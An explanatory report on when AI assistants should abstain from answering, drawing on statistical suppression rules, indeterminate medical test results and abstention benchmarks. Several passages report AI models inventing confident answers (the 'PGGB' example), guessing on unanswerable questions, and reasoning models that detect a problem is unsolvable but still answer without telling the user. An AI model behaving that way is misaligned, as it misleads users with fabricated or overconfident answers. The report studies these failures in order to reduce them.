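# When an AI assistant should decline to answer: lessons from suppressed statistics and indeterminate tests

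## Three ways of withholding an answer

Statistical agencies and medical laboratories sometimes decline to report a result because it would be too unreliable to use. An AI assistant can do the same by replying that it does not know. This is usually called abstention, and it covers both questions whose answers the assistant may not know and questions that have no answer. Agencies and laboratories follow written rules about when to withhold a result and what to put in its place. Designers of assistants are still working out their own rules, and one question is how much of the older practice they can borrow.

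Suppression means leaving an estimate out of a published table and marking the gap. *Health, United States*, a collection of tables from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), does this with percentages. Many of its tables break a percentage down by population subgroup, and in some cells an asterisk replaces the figure. The agency decides which figures to suppress by applying a general standard rather than judging each one individually. According to CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates*, the standard for percentages depends mainly on how many people the estimate is drawn from and how wide its range of uncertainty is. A milder treatment is a flag, a mark warning that a published figure is less reliable than usual. The tables flag a percentage with a double asterisk when it meets the standard but its complement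 (the share of people *without* the condition) does not.

The agency never meets the person who finds the gap in the table, perhaps a county official or a reporter. That reader can still ask a broader question. CDC's *FAQs* for WONDER, its online database, say that a larger population, time period or area usually brings fewer suppressed values. But the reader should not assume that a suppressed rate was low, as CDC's *Suppression of Rates and Counts* warns. Five cases of one type of cancer among 2,000 residents make a rate of 250 per 100,000, which is very high.

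Up to half of adults may have lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, and most of these lumps are benign (Han and Fan, 2023, *Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology*). To check a lump for cancer, a doctor draws cells out through a fine needle, and a cytopathologist (a specialist in reading cells) examines them and assigns one of six categories. One category, "atypia of undetermined significance", is for cells that look abnormal enough to raise concern, but whose abnormality is too slight or too scarce for a firmer reading. This result is indeterminate, meaning that the laboratory reports it as neither positive nor negative.

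The atypia category still carries information, unlike an empty cell in a table. Han and Fan give it an average cancer risk of 22%, against 4% for "benign" and 97% for "malignant". The 22% is probably too high, because surgeons operate mostly on the atypical lumps that look suspicious for other reasons. Cochand-Priollet and Maleki (2023) describe this bias in *Cytology and Histology of Thyroid Nodules*. The system also separates atypia from failed samples. Manucha, Sharma and Tabbara (2024), in *3rd edition*, stress that a specimen with too few cells or too much blood, but without genuine atypia, does not belong in the atypia category.

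The report goes to the referring physician, who knows what the category means and can repeat the needle sample, order a molecular test, have a surgeon remove half the gland for diagnosis, or watch and wait. *Atypia of Undetermined Significance in Thyroid Fine Needle Aspiration Cytology Revisited*, by Fernández-Aceñero, Merino and colleagues, follows 251 such patients at a Madrid hospital. A repeat sample moved most of the 186 patients who had one out of the undetermined category: 84 to benign and 46 to a more worrying category. Another 38 stayed undetermined, and 18 of the new samples were inadequate. Surgeons removed the lump in 96 of the 251 patients and found 42 malignant lesions, counting seven low-risk tumors that pathologists no longer class as cancer.

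On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three AI assistants, "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None had searched the web, and all were wrong. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

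In this case nobody withheld an answer. The decision to answer was left to the model alone, as it produced the reply, and the user received an answer that looked complete and gave no reason to check it. If the model had said "I don't know" or asked where the user had seen the letters, the user could have mentioned the film credits, for example, or looked the letters up. Three replies illustrate a failure but are too few to show how common it is. As late as September 2026, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) described language models' abstention as poor across many forms of unanswerable question. That judgment rests partly on the tests that Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues ran in *AbstentionBench* (2025) on models of the age of GPT-4o and o1. Newer models have long since replaced those.

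### The measures, with small numbers

Suppose a survey reaches a simple random sample of 400 people and 40 of them have asthma. The estimate is 10%. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure, and the **standard error** measures the typical size of that variation. For a proportion *p* from *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The **coefficient of variation** (CV), also called the relative standard error, is the standard error divided by the estimate, here 1.5/10, or 15%. A 95% **confidence interval** runs roughly 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 7.1% to 12.9%. The 95% describes how often the method works, so if the survey were repeated a hundred times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true share.

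In a subgroup of 40 people, four of whom have asthma, the estimate is still 10%, but the standard error is 4.7 points, the CV is 47%, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 19.3%. CDC notes that intervals from this simple formula contain the true value less often than they should, so NCHS uses a more cautious method (the Clopper–Pearson interval, adapted for complex surveys). In its basic form, that method gives 2.8% to 23.7% for four people in 40. A reader who saw only "10%" in both rows of a table could not tell which figure was reliable.

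Laboratories describe a test by how it performs on people whose condition they already know. **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the disease who test positive, such as 90 out of 100, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of people without the disease who test negative, such as 190 out of 200, or 95%. When some results are indeterminate, these figures depend on whether the laboratory counts them. If 20 of 100 patients with the disease get an indeterminate result and 76 of the other 80 test positive, the sensitivity is 76% with the 20 included in the denominator and 95% with them left out.

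Much the same happens with assistants. If one answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, its **coverage**, the share of questions it answers, is 80%, and its **accuracy on answered questions** is 72/80, or 90%. An assistant that answers only 20 of the 100 and gets 19 right has a higher accuracy on answered questions, 95%, but leaves 80 questions unanswered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticizes studies that report only accuracy on answered questions, because that figure doesn't show how much abstaining reduces coverage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this trade-off to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case rather than risk an error. The usual practice since then has been to measure the error rate at each level of coverage.

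To choose which questions to answer, an assistant needs some estimate of how likely it is to be right. **Calibration** is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out correct. If an assistant attaches "80% sure" to 50 answers and 40 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 30 are right, it is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. But calibration alone is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, an assistant that gets 72 of 100 questions right and attaches "72%" to every answer gives no basis for identifying the 28 it should have declined to answer.

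### Not knowing and not being permitted

An AI assistant that says "I can't help with that" may be refusing or abstaining. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal from epistemic abstention. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful or disallowed request even if it could comply. In epistemic abstention, it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, perhaps because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. Here, "abstention" means only the second, and **refusal** means declining because the request is not permitted, whether or not the assistant knows the answer.

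Researchers use the term "abstention" differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any refusal to answer, on grounds that include the question, the model's knowledge and human values. Kirichenko and colleagues draw the same line as Lim and colleagues, and exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright from their tests. OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behavior (2025) also treat uncertainty and refusal as separate problems. They list expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes, and place refusal with harmful instructions.

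The distinction between missing information and a forbidden request matters most for what the user does next. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The assistant should ask for the dog's weight, and can answer once the owner supplies it. No extra fact of that kind would make a request acceptable if the rules forbid it. There is some evidence that the two behaviors are also separate inside models. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), one small model's refusals remained largely intact after it was trained to abstain. It declined 98.4% of harmful requests in the test, up from 93.8%, and no harmless ones. Lim and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the behaviors are distinct but not independent, so a designer who adjusts one should re-test the other.

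Agencies make a similar distinction between suppressing a figure because it is unreliable and suppressing it for confidentiality, because a small count could reveal who the people in it are. A figure suppressed for confidentiality may be accurate. A register of deaths can hold an exact count of four for some county, and CDC's *Data Use Restrictions* for WONDER would still forbid users to publish it, since the rule covers any count of nine or fewer births or deaths. Confidentiality can also require an agency to hide a large and reliable number. If a table gives a total of 30 and three rows of 12, 14 and 4, hiding only the 4 doesn't protect it, because readers can subtract the other two rows from the total. The Arkansas Department of Health (2025) therefore tells its analysts to use secondary suppression, which means hiding a further cell so that nobody can work out the first.

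Suppressing a statistic for confidentiality thus corresponds to refusal, and suppressing it for unreliability corresponds to abstention. An asterisk alone would not show which reason applied. The Oregon Health Authority requires the wording "Value suppressed to protect confidentiality" for the first and a note that the estimate is statistically unreliable for the second. Sometimes a single threshold serves both purposes. CDC hides cancer counts below 16 because the rates would be unstable, and adds that the same threshold is more than sufficient to protect patients' confidentiality. From here on, "suppression" means suppression for unreliability unless confidentiality is mentioned.

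### Where the comparison is weak

An agency can calculate how unreliable its estimate is because it designed the sample. It knows how it chose the respondents and how many answered, and the standard error follows from that. A laboratory has a validated test, one whose performance somebody measured on known cases before any patient depended on it, and the test always asks the same question. (The thyroid categories are a softer case than a chemical assay, since they rest on a specialist's eye, and Manucha and colleagues report notable variability in how laboratories use the atypia category.)

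An assistant has neither advantage. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that users may ask it anything, including vague questions, questions with no known answer and questions based on a mistake, so no fixed validation study covers everything it will be asked. It must also estimate its own reliability, often with the same model that produced the doubtful answer. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 that wrong answers would be heavily penalized, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by never answering.

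A fact that appears only once in a model's training text is like a survey subgroup with a handful of respondents, because both offer too little data to support an estimate. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model that has only learned to predict the next word will invent arbitrary facts, meaning those with no pattern behind them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training reduces the problem, though most tests still reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. A statistical agency can look up the number of respondents, but an assistant composing a reply has no such count and has to infer from indirect signs that it has too little data.

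The recipients also differ, since a physician who reads "atypia of undetermined significance" has training and a list of next steps, while the person who asked about PGGB may have neither. A designer therefore has to borrow these practices one at a time, in order. The designer first sorts the reasons for giving no answer, because a question that leaves out a dog's weight calls for a different reply than one about a fact the assistant doesn't know. The next step is to measure reliability, where agencies have the most developed rules, and then to choose what the user receives in place of an answer. Only then does it make sense to set a cut-off, based on how much harm errors do, and get the assistant to follow it. After that, the designer scores the assistant with a test that doesn't deduct points for abstaining when it should, and finally audits its abstentions once real people are using it.

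## Sorting the reasons for giving no answer

"I don't know" is honest, but it leaves the user to guess whether to supply a missing detail, like the dog's weight, or to look for the answer elsewhere. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can tell these cases apart. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and told them either to answer or to say whether the problem was the question or their own ability. Asking for the reason made little difference to accuracy, compared with instructions that allowed only a plain "I don't know". The models had difficulty identifying the right reason, a problem laboratories have worked on for decades.

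### Unclear results in the laboratory

Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, divided results that are neither positive nor negative into three kinds. An *uninterpretable* result comes from a test that fell below the minimum standard, such as a urine culture that bacteria overran on the way to the laboratory. An *intermediate* result makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one. An *indeterminate* result, in their narrow use of the word, adds nothing, and the patient is as likely to have the disease as before the test. (Elsewhere, "indeterminate" keeps its broader meaning.)

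The likelihood ratio separates an intermediate result from an uninformative one. It is the share of people with the disease who get a certain result, divided by the share of people without the disease who get it. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't change the probability of disease. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) reprints the counts from a trial of CT scans for bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 10 of the 148 patients with cancer (6.8%) and 101 of the 599 without it (16.9%), so the ratio is 0.40. Among the patients with an inconclusive scan, 9% had cancer, compared with 20% of all patients and 1.6% of those with a negative scan. The inconclusive scan is therefore an intermediate result, and a doctor who ignored it would lose information about the patient's risk.

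Shinkins and colleagues first ask whether the test worked. They call a result invalid if the test failed or nobody recorded its result, and valid but inconclusive if the test worked but came out neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. The difference affects what the doctor does next. Repeating a failed test often gives a clear answer, as with a urine sample that picked up bacteria from the skin. Repeating a valid test should give the same unclear result, apart from random error and changes in the patient, so the doctor may need a different test. However, a failure can itself be a clue to the patient's condition. In one study of heart ultrasound, whether doctors could read the image depended partly on how much calcium had built up in the valve.

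Researchers often fail to report these distinctions. Shinkins and colleagues pooled 22 systematic reviews that checked whether studies of diagnostic tests followed a reporting guideline. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35%) reported their inconclusive results properly. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, which may partly reflect different readings of the guideline. For the other studies, readers can't tell whether every result was clear or the researchers dropped the unclear ones. Dropping unclear results makes a test look more accurate than it is.

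### A tuberculosis blood test, step by step

Two blood tests for tuberculosis (TB) infection are sold in the United States. Both measure how the immune system responds to TB proteins, according to CDC's *Clinical Testing Guidance for Tuberculosis*. In one, T-SPOT.TB, the laboratory separates white blood cells from the sample and places them in several small wells. Two wells, called panel A and panel B, contain TB proteins. If the patient is infected, some cells in these two wells should release a signaling protein, interferon gamma. After 16 to 24 hours, the laboratory stains the wells, and each cell that released interferon gamma leaves a spot.

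Two more wells serve as controls. The nil well contains no TB protein, so it should show few spots. The mitogen well contains a substance that makes healthy white cells respond whether or not the patient has TB, so it should show many. The result is invalid if the nil well has more than 10 spots or the mitogen well has fewer than 20, according to National Jewish Health's *Tuberculosis Interferon Gamma Release Assay*. If the controls pass, the laboratory subtracts the nil count from the higher of the two panel counts. Under the US package insert, which the State of Michigan posts online, 8 or more spots is positive and 5 to 7 is borderline. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services lists 4 or fewer as negative.

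Three invented patients show how the steps work:

| Patient | Nil | Higher TB panel | Mitogen | Panel minus nil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | over 20 | 6 | Borderline |
| B | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | Invalid: the cells barely respond |
| C | 14 | 20 | over 20 | 6 | Invalid: the background is too high |

Without the mitogen well, the laboratory would have reported patient B as negative. But B's cells hardly responded to anything, so their lack of response to TB proteins is little evidence against infection. The cause may be too few white cells or weak ones, as LMHS Lab's *Test Code QFT4 QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus, Blood* explains for the other TB test. Patient C's difference is 6 spots, the same as patient A's, but C's cells were releasing interferon gamma before they were exposed to any TB protein.

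All three patients should give another blood sample, but for different reasons. Patient A's test worked, but the count fell close to the cut-off. The manufacturer, Revvity, says the borderline zone allows for the variability of any laboratory test and for possible biological variation, so a second sample may fall clearly on one side of the cut-off. If the second result is also borderline, the package insert advises using other tests and what the doctor knows about the patient's exposure. According to Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, no guideline sets how long to wait before the retest. Patients B and C still need a test that works. If B's mitogen well fails again, the doctor has reason to check B's immune system as well as how the laboratory handled the sample.

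Retesting patient A is consistent with the rule that a valid test gives the same result twice. That rule leaves random error aside, and random error can decide a result this close to a cut-off. Winglee and colleagues, writing for CDC, found that both TB blood tests gave discordant results 6% to 8% of the time.

The tests' terms also cause confusion. For QuantiFERON, the other test, "indeterminate" means only that a control failed. QIAGEN's *QuantiFERON-TB Gold Plus test result interpretation* has no borderline category, so a patient just below the cut-off tests negative. A Los Angeles County Department of Public Health FAQ covers an indeterminate QuantiFERON and a borderline T-SPOT in one answer and attributes both to failed controls, which is wrong for patient A, whose controls were fine.

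### Matching reasons for an assistant

Most reasons an assistant may have for not answering resemble something in the laboratory. An ambiguous question, or one with a false premise, is like a spoiled specimen, since further analysis won't help and the remedy is a better question. When the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer, the case is closer to patient A's, and another source may settle it. Conflicting evidence is like two tests on the same patient that disagree. A forbidden request is like a statistic suppressed for confidentiality, and a broken search tool is like a failed control.

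Questions without an answer have no such counterpart. A patient either has TB or doesn't, even if no test can show which, whereas nobody has yet chosen the host of the 2050 Olympics. Facts that are too recent also fit badly. The answer exists, but it is more recent than the model's training and the documents the assistant can search. The assistant finds nothing, and unlike the laboratory, it has no mitogen well to show whether it could have found something.

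*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) studied this case with the video game Minecraft. The authors wrote 300 questions about features added to the game's wiki only after 31 March 2025, and let the models search only older pages. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that its documents did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, and gave 0 points for it and the figure for golden armor instead. Llama 3.3 70B, working without the documents, made up a figure of 8.

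Qwen's reply treats silence as a "no", which is the same mistake as calling patient B negative. It also fits the description of abstention failures in *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), where a model that lacks the knowledge to answer the user's question answers a different one. Thakur and colleagues count only replies like Gemma's as correct, and reject an unsupported denial even if it is true.

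By that standard, switching on thinking mode lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models working without documents, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials, so an evaluator who counted denials as abstentions would miss the problem. Giving the models five retrieved passages raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 set-ups, but letting them ask for more lowered it again in 30 of the 40. Neither newer nor larger models did reliably better.

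### How well models recognize each kind

The broadest test of these abilities is still AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, plus answerable ones to catch models that abstain too readily. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of ordinary school mathematics problems. Caveats, requests for clarification and corrections of false premises all count as abstentions. A small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

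The benchmark has six types of question. The recall figures below are for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale: the answer may have changed since training | The audience score for a TV show's latest season | 95% |
| Underspecified intent: the user's meaning is unclear | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |
| Answer unknown | The host of the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
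| Subjective | The most innovative inventor of today | 73% |
| Underspecified context: a key detail is missing | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text doesn't mention it | 69% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |

One model is weak evidence for a ranking, but Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, also had trouble with missing details and false premises. When the researchers removed the patient's details from a set of medical questions, the models almost never abstained. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66% across all datasets, and a version with fifty times as many parameters averaged 68%. None of the six types covers sources that disagree, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how an assistant handles conflicting evidence.

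Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models with versions of them that had further training in step-by-step reasoning. Average recall fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other. It fell even in mathematics and science, where that training should help most. One question was about how fast the top of a sliding ladder was moving, but it omitted the ladder's length. The reasoning model identified the omission in its written reasoning, tried several lengths, and still picked one of the multiple-choice answers.

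*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same split, with reasoning models that internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but don't tell the user. The cause may be what the training rewards, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model no practice in finding that a problem has no answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this view by showing that a different reward improved abstention. The pattern had exceptions even in 2025. For example, OpenAI's o1 showed no steady decline at higher reasoning effort.

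### Results on newer models

In October 2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues) tested eight models newer than those in AbstentionBench, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

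When the right answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. So a high abstention rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model detects when no option is right.

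However, the test has a weakness that sorting abstentions by reason would fix. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is on the list, but a model that has never come across the finding *should* abstain, whether or not the right answer is there. The single option "I abstain from answering" covers both "none of these is right" and "I don't know which is right", so the scores can't separate them. Astra, which abstained most, also had the best overall score.

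The format of the question also affects whether a model declines to answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed right answers from a reading test without offering a "none" option. Models still answered between 17% and 100% of the questions that no longer had a right answer. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite differed by 42 percentage points in how often they did this, though they were almost equally accurate on ordinary questions. Adding a "none" option lowered the range to 10% to 56%, but it also made ten of the eleven models abstain more often when they should have answered.

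Ren and colleagues measured whether models give the right reason for not answering. They scored each reason from 0 to 100, and models lost points for both missed cases and wrong labels. On factual questions without a search tool, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for identifying faulty questions but only 29 for identifying gaps in its own knowledge. On mathematics, the largest Qwen3 model scored 85 for identifying its own limits without thinking mode and 0 with it, although its accuracy barely changed. Ren and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason assume a solution exists and label the question faulty when they can't find one. A user who gets such a reply will look for a mistake in a question that has none.

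### Are the reasons separate inside the model?

A model may not fully separate the reasons for abstaining that its designer distinguishes. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for patterns of internal activity that accompany three kinds of abstention: on ambiguous questions, on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and on unsafe requests (called refusal in this report). Each kind had its own pattern, but the patterns overlapped slightly. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.16 between missing knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

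Even this small overlap affected the model's answers. When the researchers weakened the safety pattern, the model named an invented actress for a film role that it had previously said it didn't recognize. Making an assistant less quick to refuse could therefore also make it more likely to invent facts. But Itai and colleagues studied only two small models, in English, and the largest models may not work the same way.

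### Reason codes

A designer can turn these reasons into a short list of codes and have the assistant attach one whenever it gives no answer. Some codes, such as "ambiguous", describe the question and stay the same for every assistant. Others, such as "too recent" and "not known", describe the assistant and may no longer apply once the designer adds a search tool. Codes for unsolved problems need checking from time to time, because some of those problems get solved.

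Two codes will sometimes seem to fit the same question. For example, a question about copper horse armor could rest on a false premise or refer to a recent addition to the game. The assistant should use "false premise" only when it has evidence that the premise is wrong, as it does for the question about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*. If it has found nothing, "too recent" or "not known" is safer.

Since models often misjudge their own reasons, the designer should get the code from a source other than the model where possible. The software can record that a search crashed, and the designer knows the date of the newest document in the collection. For the remaining codes, an evaluator has to check the stated reason as well as the decision to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does part of this by grading the clarification that a model gives after it declines to answer.

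| Code | What to tell the user | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No answer exists | Nobody knows this yet, or it is a matter of opinion | Give what people do know, or the main views; mention when an answer may come |
| Unclear question | Which detail is missing, or which meanings are possible | Ask one specific question, then answer |
| False premise | Which assumption is wrong, and the evidence against it | Offer to answer the corrected question |
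| Too recent | The date at which the assistant's information ends, without denying that the thing exists | Search for newer sources, or name the place that publishes them |
| Conflicting evidence | That the sources disagree, and what each one claims | Compare their dates and methods; look for a further source |
| Not known | That an answer probably exists but the assistant can't give it reliably | Use a search or calculation tool, or suggest an expert |
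| Lookup failed | That the search or file did not work, so an empty result doesn't mean "no" | Try again; after a second failure, use another route |
| Not permitted | That a rule prevents the answer, rather than a lack of knowledge | Offer help that the rules allow |

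## How statistical agencies decide an estimate is too unreliable

The code "not known" is useful only if the assistant has some measure of how reliable its answer would be and a threshold below which it stops answering. Statistical agencies need both for the tables they publish, and several have written rules. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) has a particularly detailed rule, which replaced a simpler one based on the coefficient of variation (CV). The reasons for that change matter to anyone who wants to summarize reliability in a single number.

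### The NCHS rule for percentages

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out a rule that a computer can apply. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) wanted one because many of its reports have no room for a standard error or confidence interval beside each figure, and its staff can't examine every cell of a large table. The rule covers proportions, which the agency usually publishes as percentages. NCHS has used it since the 2017 edition of *Health, United States*, the collection that marks suppressed figures with asterisks.

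The computer starts with the sample size. NCHS suppresses any percentage based on fewer than 30 people, counting everyone in the group and not just those with the condition. The same minimum applies to the *effective* sample size. Many surveys draw their samples in clusters, for example by choosing a few counties and interviewing many people in each. Neighbors tend to resemble each other, so 100 people from one county provide less information than 100 people from all over the country. The **design effect** measures this loss. It is the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The effective sample size is then:

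effective sample size = actual sample size / design effect

A survey's design can greatly reduce its effective sample size. Two NCHS surveys, one of visits to doctors' offices and one of visits to hospitals, together included 411 visits for cancer of the colon or rectum, and an estimated 12.4% of such visits were to primary care offices. The design effect was about 18, so the 411 visits held about as much information as 22 independent ones. Under the rule, NCHS would suppress the 12.4% estimate. When the formula gives an effective sample size larger than the actual one, NCHS uses the actual one.

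If the sample is large enough, the computer works out a 95% confidence interval by the cautious Clopper–Pearson method, or by its adaptation for complex surveys. It then checks two widths. The absolute width is the upper limit minus the lower, in percentage points. The relative width is the absolute width divided by the estimate. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial for analysts, lays out the decisions like this:

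| Absolute width | Relative width | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points or more | Any | Suppress |
| More than 5 but less than 30 points | More than 130% | Suppress |
| More than 5 but less than 30 points | 130% or less | Publish, if the other checks are met |
| 5 points or less | Any | Publish, if the other checks are met |

In the larger asthma sample from the beginning of this report, with 40 cases among 400 people, the interval is about 6 points wide. That is about 60% of the 10% estimate, so NCHS would publish the estimate. In the smaller sample, with 4 cases among 40 people, the interval is 20.9 points wide, or 209% of the estimate, so NCHS would suppress the estimate.

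When an estimate is exactly 0% or 100%, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the estimate were perfect, and the effective sample size is undefined. NCHS therefore uses the actual sample size instead. For 0 cases among 100 people, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0% to 3.6%. Finding no cases can be important when a disease is rare, so the clearance official, who approves the report, reviews such an estimate before it is published or suppressed.

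The official also reviews estimates with fewer than 8 **degrees of freedom**, because the standard error is itself an estimate and is less reliable when a survey has few clusters. As a rule of thumb, the degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus the number of strata, the groups into which the designers divided the country before choosing clusters. The relative standard error of the estimated variance is roughly √(2/degrees of freedom), or 50% at 8 degrees of freedom. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey usually has 15, from 30 clusters in 15 strata, but a subgroup that lives in only some of the sampled places has fewer. The survey's 2013–2014 sample of Asian men aged 60 and over passed the checks on sample size and interval width but had only 7 degrees of freedom.

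Gutiérrez, in *Quality criteria for the publication of estimates from Household Surveys*, asks what an agency should do when the software reports a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0 with one degree of freedom. The estimate would meet any limit on the CV, although almost nothing supports it. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), where Gutiérrez works, also sets a minimum for the degrees of freedom.

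The clearance official looks at the sample size, the interval, the purpose of the report and whether the report has space to show the uncertainty. In short reports, an analyst can also argue for publishing an estimate that failed the rule, with a footnote. In large reports, the agency may skip the review and suppress every flagged estimate. Human judgment is therefore least available when there are many decisions to make, as there are for an assistant that answers millions of questions.

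### Same CV, different decision

Parker and colleagues tried the rule on the percentage of children aged 8 to 17 with elevated blood pressure in 2013–2014. Because of rounding, some widths in the table below differ by a tenth of a point from the gap between the limits shown.

| Group | Sample (effective) | Estimate | CV | 95% interval | Absolute width | Relative width | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
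| White | 460 (460) | 0.5% | 58.0% | 0.1–1.6% | 1.6 points | 320% | Publish |
| Black | 447 (145) | 2.0% | 58.5% | 0.3–6.4% | 6.1 points | 305% | Suppress |
| Asian | 164 (125) | 0.9% | 92.2% | 0.0–5.1% | 5.1 points | 567% | Suppress |
| Hispanic | 589 (589) | 2.5% | 20.4% | 1.4–4.1% | 2.7 points | 108% | Publish |

The estimates for white and Black children have almost the same CV, and a rule with a 30% limit would have treated both as unreliable. Under the new rule, NCHS would publish the 0.5% for white children regardless of its relative width, because the interval is less than 5 points wide. The interval for Black children is 6.1 points wide, which puts it in the middle band, where the limit on relative width is 130%. Its relative width is 305%, far above that limit, so NCHS would not publish the estimate.

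The survey examined nearly as many Black children as white children. But the interval for Black children was wider, because a design effect of about 3 left an effective sample of 145 and because the estimate was four times as high.

Whether it makes sense to publish one estimate and suppress the other depends on what the reader wants to know. For white children, the interval shows that elevated blood pressure is rare, at no more than about 16 in 1,000. For Black children, the figure could be anywhere from 3 to 64 in 1,000, and a school health service would plan differently for the two extremes. But the published 0.5% is as poor as the suppressed 2.0% for a researcher who wants to know whether the condition is two or three times as common in one group as in another, because that comparison requires *relative* precision.

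The estimate for Asian children failed the 130% limit on relative width. That limit applied because the estimate's interval was 5.1 points wide. At 5.0 points, no limit on relative width would have applied.

The rule also gives a different result when the table shows the share of children *without* elevated blood pressure. For Black children that share is 98.0%. The interval is still 6.1 points wide, but that is only 6.2% of the estimate, so NCHS would publish the figure and state in a footnote that its complement may be unreliable. Readers can then recover the suppressed 2.0% by subtraction. NCHS accepts this because suppressing both figures whenever one fails could remove important information.

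### Why NCHS dropped the CV

A limit on the CV is too strict with small percentages and too lenient with large ones. The 2.0% estimate and its complement, 98.0%, describe the same children and have the same standard error, 1.17 points. But dividing that error by 2.0 gives a CV of 58.5%, while dividing it by 98.0 gives 1.2%.

Leniency is the more dangerous fault because it allows agencies to publish unreliable figures. In an example from Gutiérrez, a survey estimates primary school attendance in the richest fifth of households at 85%, with an interval from 48.2% to 100%. The lower limit implies a CV of about 22%, which passes a 30% rule even though the interval covers about half of all possible values.

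Estimates for colon and rectal cancer visits show how the old rule could err in both directions. An estimated 53.4% of these visits were to medical specialists, with a CV of 15.3% and an interval from 36.5% to 69.8%. The old rule would have accepted this estimate, but the new one suppresses it because the interval is over 30 points wide. Only 0.6% of the visits were to emergency departments, with a CV of 64.3% and an interval from 0.1% to 1.9%. The old rule would have rejected this estimate, although it shows fairly precisely that such visits are rare.

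The relative width has the same fault as the CV, which is why NCHS combines it with the absolute width. In the middle band, the new limit is close to the old one, because an ordinary 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so a relative width of 130% corresponds to a CV of about 33%. The main change is at the two ends, where very narrow intervals now pass and very wide ones fail, whatever their relative width. Parker (2022), in *NCHS Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts*, told the agency's scientific advisers that the change generally, though not always, led to more published estimates. NCHS still applies a 30% CV limit to averages, such as mean blood pressure.

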